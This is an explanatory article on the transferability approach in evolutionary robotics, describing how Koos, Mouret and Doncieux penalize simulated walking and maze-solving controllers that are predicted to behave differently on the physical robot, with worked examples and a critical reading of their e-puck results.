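# The Transferability Approach: Penalizing Robot Behaviors That Work Only in Simulation

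## Why do behaviors evolved in simulation fail on real robots?

The transferability approach is a method for designing robot controllers in a computer simulation so that they also work on the physical robot. A controller is the program, or the set of parameters, that turns time and sensor readings into motor commands. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed the method in Paris between 2010 and 2013 as part of their work in evolutionary robotics, the branch of robotics that designs robots by artificial selection. The method scores every candidate controller on how well it does its task in simulation and on how closely its simulated behavior is likely to match what the physical robot would do. The second score is predicted from a few tests on the robot. The method is meant to shrink the reality gap, which is the loss of performance when a controller optimized in simulation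 runs on the physical robot.

### Evolving a controller

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a four-legged robot that should walk as far as possible in ten seconds. Its eight motors all follow sine waves, which are determined by two numbers between 0 and 1. One number sets the posture around which the legs swing, and the other sets how wide they swing. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a random population of these pairs. Each pair is a genotype, the code for one candidate gait.

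According to the review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), the algorithm evaluates a candidate by translating its genotype into a controller, putting the robot in its environment, letting it act for a while, and computing a fitness value from what happened. Fitness is the task score that evolution maximizes, here the distance walked. Selection then picks fitter genotypes as parents. Mutation changes their numbers at random, crossover mixes the numbers of two parents, and the offspring form the next generation. The cycle repeats until the evaluation budget runs out or a candidate is good enough.

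Much of the appeal of evolution is that nobody has to specify how a leg should move. The same loop can tune two numbers or all the connection weights of a neural network, but it needs many trials. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, put a typical run at hundreds of thousands of evaluations. He cited an experiment by Floreano and Mondada in which a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, took 65 hours to evolve collision-free navigation over 100 generations of 39 minutes each. Someone also has to keep the robot powered, return it to its starting position and repair it when it breaks. Even a modest search, with 40 controllers in each of 200 generations, would require 8,000 ten-second walks, or 22 hours of walking, not counting the time spent returning the robot to the start.

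A simulator avoids most of these problems. It can run faster than real time and on many processor cores at once, and nothing wears out. Silva, Correia and Christensen explain in *Evolutionary Robotics* (2016) that this is why researchers mostly evolve controllers in simulation and transfer only the finished ones to the robot.

### How selection finds the simulator's errors

Jakobi pointed out that a simulator includes only a finite set of the world's features and models even those inaccurately. For a walking robot, the worst inaccuracies are usually where the feet meet the floor. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To stay fast, simulators replace all this with simpler models, such as single contact points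 or springs with dampers. A gait that plants each foot firmly and lifts it cleanly may hardly be affected, but if a gait gets its thrust from a foot that slides as it pushes, the distance it covers in simulation depends on the physics that the simulator approximates worst.

Unstable gaits are also sensitive to small errors in the simulation. A robot that stays balanced throughout its stride can tolerate a small error in friction or mass, but a bounding robot is out of balance much of the time, so a slightly wrong landing alters the next push-off, which alters the next landing. Mouret and colleagues identify poorly modeled slippage and the sensitivity of dynamic gaits as the main sources of the gap between simulation and reality on their four-legged robot. On the real robot, the gaits that performed best in simulation covered on average about a third of the predicted distance.

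Errors of this kind matter more under selection than they would if researchers picked gaits at random, because the simulator would then overestimate some and underestimate others. Suppose that one gait covers 900 mm both in simulation and on the floor, while another covers 1,300 mm in simulation but only 400 mm on the floor because the simulator models foot slip incorrectly. Selection uses only simulated fitness, so the second gait leaves more offspring. Some of their mutations rely more on the slip error and score higher still. After thousands of evaluations, the winner is quite likely to be a gait whose performance the simulator overestimates.

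Mouret and colleagues contrast this with engineering practice, where most engineers have an intuition for the limits of their simulation tools and avoid designs that depend on what the tools get wrong. Optimizers such as evolutionary algorithms, they write, "have no reason to avoid exploiting every badly modeled phenomena" that raises the score. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that simulated robots commonly "explode". A joint constraint breaks and the main body shoots off at high speed, which earns an excellent score for distance. Other simulated robots leap implausibly high when they hit the ground. A person watching the animation would reject these behaviors at once, but a gait that gets slightly too much grip looks reasonable on screen.

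The problem remains unsolved, and it also affects methods other than evolution. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that control policies trained by current methods can score well simply by exploiting modeling errors and corner cases of the simulator, and that running these policies on a real robot can endanger the robot and people near it. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference in one policy's score between the two. The evolutionary robotics papers use "reality gap" for the loss of performance itself.

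### What researchers had tried by 2010

The most direct responses were to evolve behaviors on the robot itself, despite the drawbacks, or to evolve them in simulation and then continue for a few generations on the robot, as Nolfi and colleagues proposed in 1994.

Jakobi kept the simulator but added random noise to its unreliable parts. Because those parts then vary from one evaluation to the next, a controller that depends on them cannot score well consistently. Mouret and colleagues objected that he gave no general method for choosing which parts to make noisy and how, and that the choice is especially hard for legged robots.

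Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, improved the simulator instead. One evolutionary algorithm adjusted a population of simulators to fit data from the robot's exploratory movements, and another evolved gaits in the best of them. This approach is limited, according to Mouret and colleagues, because automatic adjustment is unlikely to produce a good model of fluid dynamics inside a simulator built for rigid bodies.

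### The proposal of 2010

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010), in *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers*, left their imperfect simulator unchanged and had the search learn to avoid behaviors that the simulator reproduces badly. They presented the idea in July 2010 at GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation, in Portland, Oregon. *The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) gives the full account of the same method. It appeared online in 2012 and in print in February 2013.

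The transferability approach rests on two hypotheses. One is that, for many physical systems, people can build a simulator that is accurate for some of the possible behaviors, if not all. Mouret and colleagues point out that physicists have studied the dynamics of rigid bodies since the seventeenth century, so it would be surprising if a modern physics engine were wrong about everything. The method also needs some of the accurately simulated behaviors to do the task well, or there is nothing useful to steer towards. Whether any do depends on the robot and simulator, and only tests on the robot can settle it.

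The other hypothesis is that efficiency in simulation conflicts with transferability, which is how closely a controller's behavior in simulation matches its behavior on the physical robot. The 2010 paper attributes the reality gap mainly to this conflict, because the best simulated solutions often depend on phenomena that the simulator models poorly, as the most dynamic gaits do. Without the conflict, the extra score would be unnecessary, because a search for distance alone would find gaits that transfer anyway.

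Transferability is how closely a robot's behavior in reality matches its behavior in simulation, which is not quite the same as whether it succeeds at its task. Jakobi counted a controller as having crossed the reality gap if the robot reliably did the job, even if it moved differently than in simulation. Koos and his coauthors penalize the mismatch itself, which they call disparity, so a behavior with high disparity has low transferability.

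### Searching with two objectives

If distance and transferability conflict, the search has to compare a fast gait of doubtful accuracy with a slow one that should transfer well. Adding the two scores would require someone to decide beforehand how many millimeters of walking a unit of disparity is worth. Multi-objective algorithms avoid that decision by using Pareto dominance. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto front, and moving along it to improve one objective always worsens another.

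The six gaits below have invented scores. The search wants a long simulated distance and a low predicted disparity.

| Gait | Simulated distance (mm) | Predicted disparity | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 | 90 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 30 | 1 |
| C | 900 | 20 | 1 |
| D | 600 | 10 | 1 |
| E | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| F | 500 | 50 | 3 |

Gait B dominates E because it carries the robot farther and has a lower predicted disparity. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A goes farther but its predicted disparity is higher. A, B, C and D are all on the Pareto front. A search on simulated distance alone would have returned A.

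Koos and his coauthors used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002). In each generation, NSGA-II pools the parents with their offspring so that good solutions aren't lost just because they are old. It finds the Pareto front of the pool, sets those solutions aside, finds the front of what remains, and repeats this until every solution has a rank. Then it fills the next generation front by front, starting with the best.

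Usually some front has more members than there are places left, and NSGA-II then keeps the solutions in less crowded regions. If the six gaits are three parents and three offspring competing for three places, the best front has four members, so one must be removed. The algorithm always keeps the two ends of the front, here A and D. For each of the others, it takes the gap between the solution's two neighbors on each objective, divides it by the range of that objective, and adds the results. B's neighbors are A and C, so its sum is 400/700 + 70/80, or about 1.45. C's neighbors are B and D, so its sum is 400/700 + 20/80, or about 0.82. C is removed because its sum is smaller. The remaining solutions are spread along the trade-off between distance and disparity, and the user can wait until the end of the run to decide how much risk to accept.

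### Predicting what nobody has tested

The simulator can quickly compute the distance for every candidate. Measuring disparity requires testing the controller on the physical robot, and a search produces thousands of candidates, too many to test this way. The approach therefore estimates disparity with a surrogate model, a fast approximation learned from a small number of physical tests.

Surrogate models were already common in evolutionary computation, but they usually replaced the fitness function. Koos and his coauthors could have used their hardware trials that way, to predict directly how far each gait would carry the real robot. Mouret and colleagues argue against this because a fitness model built from a few trials would also be imperfect, so the search would probably run into a new reality gap between the model and the robot. They add that the model would have to capture how motor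 commands produce movement, which amounts to rediscovering the mechanics of jointed bodies from a few trajectories.

Recognizing when a simulation is unreliable can be much easier than predicting the motion correctly. If the simulator is wrong whenever the legs move very fast, a threshold on step frequency catches most of the bad cases. If it is wrong when robots bounce, a limit on body height is enough. The physics engine still predicts the motion, and the surrogate only has to learn where those predictions are unreliable.

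That argument about which of two things is easier to learn is plausible, but it does not guarantee that a dozen or so trials are enough to learn the easier one. Jin, Wang and colleagues note that surrogates trained on limited data inevitably contain approximation errors, which can mislead an evolutionary search. A search that scores candidates on predicted transferability can favor a gait because the prediction is wrong, just as a search that scores them on simulated distance can favor a gait because the simulator is wrong. The method's success therefore depends heavily on which controllers the algorithm tests on the robot, and when.

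## How does the transferability approach work, step by step?

The 2013 algorithm alternates between evolution in simulation and occasional hardware trials, so the surrogate model improves during the search. Mouret and colleagues chose this over the simpler schedule of running all the trials beforehand and fitting the surrogate once. The population moves toward peaks of high fitness, so later trials give data on the controllers that the search has reached. At any moment, the surrogate needs to be accurate only for the current population. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) made this point in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, when they adapted the method to a damaged six-legged robot.

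### One generation

A run begins with a random population and one hardware trial, which gives the surrogate its first data point. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. The simulator runs every controller in the population and returns its fitness, such as the distance walked.
2. From the same simulation, the algorithm computes a few behavioral features, which are numbers that summarize what the robot did.
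3. The surrogate model predicts each controller's disparity from these features.
4. The algorithm gives each controller a diversity score. This is the distance between its features and those of the nearest controller already tested on the robot.
5. If some controllers have a diversity score above a preset threshold, the algorithm draws one of them at random and the experimenters run it on the robot. If none do, there is no trial in this generation.
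6. After a trial, the algorithm adds the measured disparity to the surrogate's data.
7. NSGA-II selects the next generation on three objectives: high fitness, low predicted disparity and high diversity.

Only the fifth step can involve the robot. If every generation had a robot trial, a run of 200 generations would need about 200 trials, and the diversity threshold makes the actual number much lower.

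Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) call fitness and transferability the two main objectives. Diversity helps the search but plays no part in choosing the final controller.

### Measuring disparity

After a hardware trial, the experimenters have two records of the same controller, one from the simulator and one from the robot. There are many ways to compare them. Mouret and colleagues mention the distance covered, the path of the center of mass, the joint angles and the contacts between legs and ground. They add that the best choice depends heavily on the task and the simulator.

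The 2013 algorithm compares paths. If s(t) is the position of the simulated robot at time step t, and r(t) is the position of the real one, the disparity of controller c is

D(c) = (1/Z) · Σₜ ‖s(t) − r(t)‖²

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two positions, the sum runs over all time steps, and Z is a normalizing factor.

Suppose both robots have moved 100 mm after one second. After two and three seconds, the simulated robot has moved 200 and 300 mm, but the real one has moved only 150 and 200 mm. The squared differences are 0, 2,500 and 10,000, which add up to 12,500 before normalization. Doubling the error from 50 to 100 mm quadruples its contribution, so the measure most heavily penalizes behaviors that drift far from the simulation.

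Koos and his coauthors call this measure a mean, but their printed formula sums the squared differences without dividing by the number of time steps. If all trials last equally long, this multiplies every disparity by the same number, so it doesn't change which controller looks more transferable. But a disparity threshold taken from the paper would be much more lenient if applied to a mean.

Comparing whole paths is stricter than comparing the distance covered. A simulated robot might walk steadily to the 600 mm mark while the real one lurches forward 900 mm and then slides back 300 mm. Both end up 600 mm from the start, but only by luck, and with a slightly different gait the distances might not match. Comparing the paths reveals the mismatch. Mouret and colleagues calculated disparity both ways on their four-legged robot, and the two measures agreed on the main point, that one region of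 gaits with high simulated fitness did not transfer, while much of the rest of the high-fitness area did.

The stricter measure needs better equipment because it requires tracking the robot's position throughout the trial. Mouret and colleagues used a 3D motion capture system. Koos, Cully and Mouret wanted a robot that could adapt on its own, without external cameras, so they compared only forward distance, which the robot estimated with a camera on its back.

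### Describing a behavior in a few numbers

The surrogate has to predict disparity for controllers that have never run on the robot, so its input must be something the computer can obtain without the robot. Mouret and colleagues advise against using the genotype, the obvious candidate, because its link to behavior is often complicated. A small change to one connection in a neural network can turn a walk into a fall, and two very different networks can produce the same walk. Many genotypes, such as neural networks of varying structure, are also hard to use as input to a regression model.

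They propose to use the simulated behavior instead. Each controller has already been run in the simulator to measure its fitness, so describing its behavior takes almost no extra computation. For the four-legged robot, the features were the distance covered, the average height of the robot's center and its final heading.

Koos and colleagues explain the advantage by analogy with human judgment. Most people can watch a simulated robot and guess whether its behavior would work in reality, but they would find this much harder from the control parameters alone. They would first have to work out how the robot moves, which the simulator already computes.

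The algorithm also uses features to measure the behavioral distance between two controllers, which is the distance between their feature vectors. Features with different units or ranges need a common scale. Otherwise, a 200 mm difference in distance walked would outweigh a 20 mm difference in body height, even if body height distinguishes a bounding gait from a crawling one.

The user must draw on knowledge of the robot to choose features such that behaviors with similar features also have similar disparities. If the simulator's errors depend on something that no feature captures, a reliable gait and an unreliable one can have identical features, and more trials won't help the surrogate distinguish them.

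### Predicting disparity from earlier trials

The 2013 algorithm predicts disparity by inverse distance weighting. It averages the disparities measured so far and gives more weight to tested controllers whose behavior is close to that of the new one. If the tested controllers have disparities D₁, D₂ and so on, and their behavioral distances from the new controller are b₁, b₂ and so on, the prediction is

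D̂(c) = (Σᵢ Dᵢ / bᵢ²) / (Σᵢ 1 / bᵢ²)

Suppose that the robot has tested three controllers:

| Tested controller | Measured disparity | Distance from new controller | Weight (1/distance²) | Weight × disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 115.1 | 68.4 |

The prediction is 68.4 divided by 115.1, or about 0.59. The plain average of the three disparities is 1.73. The prediction is much lower because the nearest tested controller transferred well and has 87 percent of the total weight. The second controller's disparity is so large that it still accounts for almost two thirds of the predicted value.

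Squaring the distances gives the nearest tested controllers more influence on the prediction. With plain distances, the weights would be 10, 3.3 and 2, and the prediction would rise to 1.13. In both versions, the prediction at a tested controller equals the measured value, and all predictions stay within the range of the measured values.

Suppose the experimenters run the new controller on the robot and measure a disparity of 2.5, much worse than predicted. This result also raises the predicted disparity of similar controllers, so one trial can make a whole group of similar gaits less attractive without testing each one. For example, take another untested controller at a distance of 0.1 from the one they just ran, and at distances of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45 from the three tested earlier. Its predicted disparity rises from 1.19 to 1.98 after the trial.

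At the start of a run, the formula has only one measurement to average, so it predicts the same disparity for every controller. Until the robot has tested a second controller, selection therefore depends only on fitness and diversity.

Mouret and colleagues chose inverse distance weighting because it is simple and worked well enough, and they note that any other regression or interpolation method could replace it. It needs no training, has few settings and works with a handful of data points. However, it doesn't indicate how much to trust a prediction, and it always returns one, even when the nearest tested controller is so far away that the prediction is little more than a guess. The diversity score partly makes up for this, because it is high where there are no trials nearby.

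### Choosing the next hardware trial

Testing a controller that behaves almost like one already tested adds little, because the surrogate's prediction for it already relies mostly on a real measurement. The algorithm therefore considers only controllers whose diversity score is above the threshold. The threshold also affects how often the robot is used. A low threshold allows a trial in nearly every generation, while a high one stops the trials once the tested controllers cover the population's behaviors reasonably well.

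Making diversity an objective also affects selection. In the table of six invented gaits, gait B dominated gait E. Suppose B resembles a gait the robot has already tested and has a diversity score of 0.1, while E is unlike any tested gait and scores 0.4. B no longer dominates E, because E is better on one objective. E can therefore stay in the population long enough for the robot to test it. If E transfers well, the prediction was too pessimistic, and the predictions for similar gaits improve. If it transfers badly, the test result steers the search away from those gaits.

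Once the robot has tested a controller, that controller's diversity score falls to zero, and the scores of similar controllers fall as well. The diversity score then favors behaviors that are still untested.

The algorithm chooses at random among the eligible controllers, regardless of their fitness or predicted disparity, so it may test a gait that nobody would want to use. The waste is limited because the controllers in the population have already survived selection, though some survive only because they are unusual. A different rule could weigh how promising a controller is against how informative its trial would be, but it would need a surrogate that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

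Later versions fixed the number of trials in advance. Mouret and colleagues describe a version that runs one trial every 20 generations, on the individual that differs most from the rest of the population. That makes about ten trials over 200 generations. Koos and colleagues tested a random member of the population every 40 generations, for a total of 25 trials over 1,000 generations. They chose at random because the method is simple and unbiased, and because the other rules they tried in preliminary experiments brought no significant improvement.

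### Why disparity is an objective

The more familiar ways to discourage unreliable controllers are to subtract a penalty from the fitness or to reject every controller whose predicted disparity is above a limit.

With a penalty, each gait's score would be its simulated distance minus a weight times its predicted disparity, so the winner would depend on the weight. Among the six invented gaits, gait A, with a distance of 1,300 mm and a disparity of 90, wins for any weight below 5. B wins between 5 and 10, C between 10 and 30, and D, the slowest gait on the front, above 30. If the chosen weight turns out badly, the search has to start again, and the predictions change after every trial.

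A penalty can also miss useful compromises. A gait with a distance of 700 mm and a disparity of 16 would be on the Pareto front, between C (900 mm and 20) and D (600 mm and 10). But it would never have the highest score, because either C or D would score higher at any weight. NSGA-II would rank it in the best front.

After one trial, every controller has the same predicted disparity, so a hard limit on it would accept either the whole population or none of it. Later in the run, if the surrogate wrongly predicted a high disparity for a good gait, a strict limit could remove that gait and its relatives from the population. The algorithm picks its trials from the population, so the robot couldn't test them, and the wrong prediction would have little chance of being corrected. When disparity is one of three objectives, a gait with a poor prediction can survive because it has high fitness or is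 unlike anything tested, and a trial may then correct the prediction.

The Pareto treatment also has a drawback. NSGA-II spreads the population along the whole front, so some of the computation goes into very reliable gaits that hardly move the robot, and some into fast gaits that will never work on it. This wasted effort is usually minor in simulation, but it matters more when these gaits are tested on the robot.

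Mouret and colleagues treat the Pareto method as optional. They write that they are "essentially optimizing the fitness under the constraint of the transferability" and regard multi-objective algorithms as an established way to impose soft constraints. They note that a constrained evolutionary algorithm could also work, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later make the same point.

Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, treated transferability more like a constraint. Their algorithm evolves an archive of hundreds of simple controllers, each of which takes a six-legged robot to a different spot. A new controller can replace the stored one that ends up nearest to it. If the new controller's transferability score is below a threshold, the two compete on transferability alone. Above the threshold, they compete on the quality of the movement, measured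 by how well the robot's final heading lines up with its path. Cully and Mouret put transferability first because the quality of a controller that doesn't transfer may not be reproducible on the robot. An unreliable controller can still stay in the archive until a more reliable one is found, so the threshold doesn't reject anything outright.

### Choosing the final controller

At the end of a run, the algorithm returns a front of controllers that trade off fitness against disparity, and the user picks one. In the 2013 method, the user first discards every controller whose predicted disparity is above a threshold, then chooses the remaining controller nearest the ideal point. This point represents an imaginary controller with the best fitness and the lowest disparity, so the nearest real controller has the smallest combined shortfall on the two objectives.

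A threshold of 50 would remove gait A from the invented example and leave B, C and D. The best distance among them is 1,000 mm and the lowest disparity is 10, so these two values define the ideal point. Millimeters and units of disparity aren't comparable, so suppose that the user divides each shortfall by the range of that objective, which is 400 mm for distance and 20 for disparity:

| Gait | Shortfall in distance | Shortfall in disparity | Distance from ideal point |
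|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 20/20 = 1 | 1 |
| C | 100/400 = 0.25 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 0.56 |
| D | 400/400 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

C is nearest and becomes the final controller. With a threshold of 100, A would have remained a candidate. The ideal point would then be 1,300 mm with a disparity of 10, and the ranges would be 700 mm and 80. B would be chosen, with a distance of 0.50 against 0.58 for C. So the user's preferences affect the result through the threshold and the scaling, but changing them doesn't require a new search.

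The choice is simpler for tasks where success is easy to judge. A robot in a maze either reaches the correct end or doesn't, so there is little sense in trading some success for more reliability. The user can discard the controllers that fail in simulation and choose the remaining one with the lowest predicted disparity.

For their walking robot, Mouret and colleagues describe an even simpler rule, which picks the controller with the highest simulated fitness among those that are transferable enough. In the example, a threshold of 50 would select B. This rule depends more on the threshold, because the controller it picks will often be close to the limit.

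Koos and colleagues also chose the controller on the front that was fastest in simulation and had a predicted error within 0.1 meters, but they then tested it on the robot. From all the controllers tested on the robot, including those tested during the search, they selected the one that had walked farthest. If the surrogate was wrong about the last candidate, they could fall back on an earlier one that had already worked on the robot.

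### Is disparity really easier to learn than real fitness?

Because the physics engine already predicts the motion, a surrogate that models disparity only has to estimate when that prediction is unreliable. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later added that effects missing from the simulator, such as aerodynamics, are hard to model from about twenty experiments, while many cheating behaviors, such as those of the exploding robots, are easy to dismiss. The surrogate can reject such a behavior without predicting what the real robot would do.

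Koos and colleagues compare this with an injury. A patient can usually predict which movements will hurt but needs a doctor to find the cause.

The argument is good, but it combines two differences. Mouret and colleagues contrast a model that predicts real fitness from the genotype with one that predicts disparity from simulated behavior. The second model has a different target and also a much more helpful input, since the simulator has already computed the mechanics. A fitness model could also take the simulated behavior as input and learn how many millimeters to add to or subtract from the simulated distance. For a robot that walks forward, the disparity used by Koos and colleagues is the absolute value of that correction. Neither model would have to rediscover mechanics, so avoiding that task can hardly make disparity much easier to learn than the correction.

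The remaining difference is how accurate each model must be. A search on corrected fitness compares gaits by their predicted real distance, so an error of 100 mm can rank the wrong one first. A search that uses disparity as a warning can tolerate larger errors. If a gait's true disparity is 90 and the surrogate predicts 60, selection still favors gaits with predicted disparities of 20 or 30. This advantage shrinks toward the end of the run, when the remaining candidates all have fairly low predicted disparities and the choice depends on small differences between them.

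The same idea can also be used beyond the gap between simulation and reality. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues applied it to robot controllers that should work in many environments. Testing a controller in a few environments is fast but incomplete, like simulation, while testing it in many is slow but more accurate, like testing in reality.

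### Replacing interpolation with foot contacts and regression

Three features may be enough for a robot whose gait depends on two numbers. The six-legged robot of Koos and colleagues had 24 control parameters, and it was hard to know in advance which few features would separate reliable gaits from unreliable ones, especially since the robot might be damaged in unforeseen ways. So they gave the surrogate a much more detailed description of each gait. For every leg and every time step, it received a 1 if the simulated foot touched the ground and a 0 if it didn't. Biologists and roboticists often describe gaits this way.

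The motors received new commands every 30 milliseconds, so a three-second walk has about 100 time steps, which gives roughly 600 inputs for six legs. Inverse distance weighting would work poorly with so many inputs. Most pairs of gaits would differ in many contacts, so the tested controllers would tend to be about equally far from any new one, and the prediction would be close to a plain average.

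Koos and colleagues used support vector regression instead. In the linear form that they chose, the model gives each input its own weight and adds up the weights of all the contacts that occur:

D̂(c) = a + Σ w(n,t) · k(n,t)

Here k(n,t) is 1 if leg n touches the ground at time step t and 0 otherwise, w(n,t) is the learned weight for that contact, and a is a constant. With at most 25 trials and about 600 weights, many different sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. Support vector regression chooses among them by ignoring small errors and penalizing large weights, which keeps any one contact from dominating the prediction without good evidence. Koos and colleagues picked the method because it handles many inputs and is fast to train and use.

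Suppose the real robot has lost a leg, while the simulated robot still has all six. Gaits that put weight on the missing leg go wrong in reality, so their disparity is high. The regression gives positive weights to that leg's contacts, so a gait that keeps the leg in the air gets a lower predicted disparity. The robot can learn to avoid using the leg without identifying what is broken. But a linear model adds up contacts separately, so it can't capture a case where two feet cause a problem only when they touch the ground together.

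This version also uses diversity only to keep the population from settling on one kind of gait too early, and no longer to decide which controllers the robot tests. Each controller's diversity score is its average distance from all the others in the population, calculated from the 24 control parameters.

Cully and Mouret used the same regression on foot contacts for their collection of walking controllers. The table compares the three versions.

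| | Original algorithm (2013) | T-Resilience | Behavioral repertoire |
|---|---|---|---|
| What disparity compares | Path of the robot | Forward distance | Position after three seconds |
| Input to the surrogate | A few behavioral features | Foot contacts over time | Foot contacts over time |
| Surrogate model | Inverse distance weighting | Linear support vector regression | Linear support vector regression |
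| When a trial takes place | At most once per generation | Every 40 generations | Every 50 generations |
| Which controller is tested | Random choice among those unlike earlier ones | Random member of the population | Random member of the population or archive |

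## What did it achieve on a wheeled robot in a maze?

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the original algorithm on two robots. The simpler one was the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot with obstacle and light sensors around its body. Its task came from a maze experiment that Jakobi had designed for the Khepera to test his noise-based method, which let them compare the two methods on a problem he had already solved.

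### The task and the network

The robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and drives up the corridor. On the way it passes through a beam of light from the left or the right, and at the junction it has to turn toward the side the light came from. By then it has left the beam, so it can't solve the maze by reacting to its current sensor readings. A single correct turn proves little, because a robot that always turns left is correct half the time.

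The controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Jakobi used recurrent networks, in which signals can travel in loops, so a neuron that the light switches on can stay active after the light is gone. This gives the robot a simple memory.

As in Jakobi's experiment, a genotype of 140 bits describes the whole network. His networks had ten neurons in two mirrored halves, so the genotype only had to describe five of them, with 28 bits each. Four bits set the neuron's threshold, the input it needs to fire. The other 24 describe up to three incoming connections, with four bits for each connection's strength and four for the neuron it comes from. Four bits can specify 16 neurons but only ten exist, and a connection from any of the other six has no effect. Mutation can therefore add or remove a connection by changing a single bit. There are about 10⁴² possible genotypes.

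### A simulator without a junction

Jakobi's simulator uses two separate straight corridors in place of a T-maze. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so in most of the maze they give the same readings as in an endless straight corridor, which is easy to simulate. The simulated robot drives along the first corridor for a set distance. The program then turns it by 90 degrees and puts it in the middle of the second corridor, facing the wall, where it has to go left or right. The whole simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

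This arrangement matches a real junction except behind the robot. The simulated robot has an unbroken wall at its back, while the real one has the opening of the corridor it just left.

Koos and his coauthors also used a simulator that leaves out the junction, so evolved networks can rely on this error. Suppose one network starts a turn when the rear sensors detect a wall. The robot would turn perfectly in simulation, but in the real maze those sensors would point into the open corridor, and the robot might drive into the wall ahead. Another network might use only the front and side sensors and behave the same way in both mazes. The two networks could have equal simulated fitness, so selection based on that fitness would not favor the second.

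The surrogate model has to tell such networks apart from six behavioral features of the simulated run. Koos and his coauthors compared the transferability approach with five other methods:

| Method | How it searches | What the robot is used for |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only baseline | Evolution in the simulator | Running the winner |
| Noise-based method | Evolution in a simulator with random variations | Running the winner |
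| Local search | Evolution in the simulator, then small changes on the robot | Improving the winner |
| Evolution on the robot | Evolution without a simulator | Evaluating every controller |
| Surrogate model of real fitness | Evolution on predicted real scores | Providing data on real scores |
| Transferability approach | Evolution in the simulator on fitness, predicted disparity and diversity | Providing data on disparity |

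### Scores in simulation and on the robot

The controllers from the simulation-only baseline scored an average of 1,696 mm in simulation but only 832 mm on the robot, and just 3 of the 10 runs produced a controller that solved the real maze. With the transferability approach, the controllers scored an average of 1,644 mm in simulation and 1,645 mm on the robot, and all 10 runs produced a controller that solved the real maze. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, a difference this large in the number of successful runs would occur in only about 3 of 1,000 such comparisons.

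The baseline's average of 832 mm combines three successful controllers with seven failures. If the three successes scored about 1,650 mm on the robot, as the successful controllers from the transferability approach did, the seven failures would have averaged about 480 mm. The standard deviation would then be more than 500 mm, and few if any controllers would have scored close to the average.

The transferability approach lowered the simulated score by 52 mm, or 3 percent, and almost doubled the real score. So the conflict between efficiency and transferability was mild in this maze. Any controller that makes the correct turn without hitting anything gets most of the possible score, so there were many good ones to choose from. The search mainly had to avoid those that depended on the simulator's errors.

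Evolution on the robot and the surrogate model of real fitness both stayed near 470 mm, about as low as the baseline's failures seem to have been. Both had to learn the task from very few real trials for a network of this size. Jakobi's evolutionary runs took about 1,000 generations, with 300 fitness evaluations per generation and ten simulated trials per evaluation. He calculated that this would take more than 17 months on a real robot, while his simulator needed about four hours. The low scores therefore show that even a faulty simulator helps a lot when robot time is scarce, but they are little evidence of what either method could do with more real trials.

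### How to read ten out of ten

Koos and his coauthors tested only controllers that performed optimally in simulation, and they ended a run as soon as one succeeded on the robot. The first rule saves trials, because a controller that can't solve the simulated maze is unlikely to solve the real one. The second is reasonable for anyone who only needs a working robot. But together the two rules change what the 100 percent success rate means.

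The success rate is for searches that could try several controllers. Each run continued until a controller worked, and all ten runs found one within their budget. A controller with a low predicted disparity may still fail on its first try on the robot. Estimating how often that happens would also require counting the controllers that failed before the successful one. The baseline had only one attempt per run, and more attempts would have improved its result too.

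The rules also explain much of the close match between 1,644 and 1,645 mm. Only controllers with near-optimal scores in simulation were tested on the robot, and a run continued until one did well there, so the two averages were bound to be close. They could agree to the millimeter even if individual controllers did somewhat better or worse on the robot than in simulation, because those differences can cancel out.

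The final controllers also never had to pass a fresh test, which is another limitation. A real robot never starts in exactly the same position twice, and its sensors are noisy, so a controller that works only two times out of three has a good chance of passing a single test. The run would then stop and count as a success.

Jakobi, whose standard was reliable success, ran one evolved network through 60 consecutive trials on the Khepera, 20 in each of three corridor widths, with the light on each side half the time. The robot turned correctly in all 60, including those in an 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any used in the network's simulated trials.

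However, Jakobi reported these trials for a single network, which he described as typical. His result is strong evidence that this network was reliable, but weak evidence about how often his method produces such a network. The e-puck experiment is better evidence about how often its method succeeds, because it covers ten independent runs, though a method that succeeds in only 70 percent of runs would still produce ten successes about 3 percent of the time. It is weaker evidence about the reliability of each controller, which could have been measured by running each of the ten final controllers another 20 times.

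### Was the comparison with the noise-based method fair?

The noise-based method succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, no more than the simulation-only baseline. This is surprising, because the method had worked so well on almost the same task. Koos and his coauthors had to guess details they couldn't find in Jakobi's papers, and they acknowledge that their choices may have hurt the method's performance.

Jakobi's method requires the designer to randomize the unreliable parts of the simulator. The designer must also decide which parts the controller may rely on, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands, and vary those slightly so that the controller tolerates small modeling errors.

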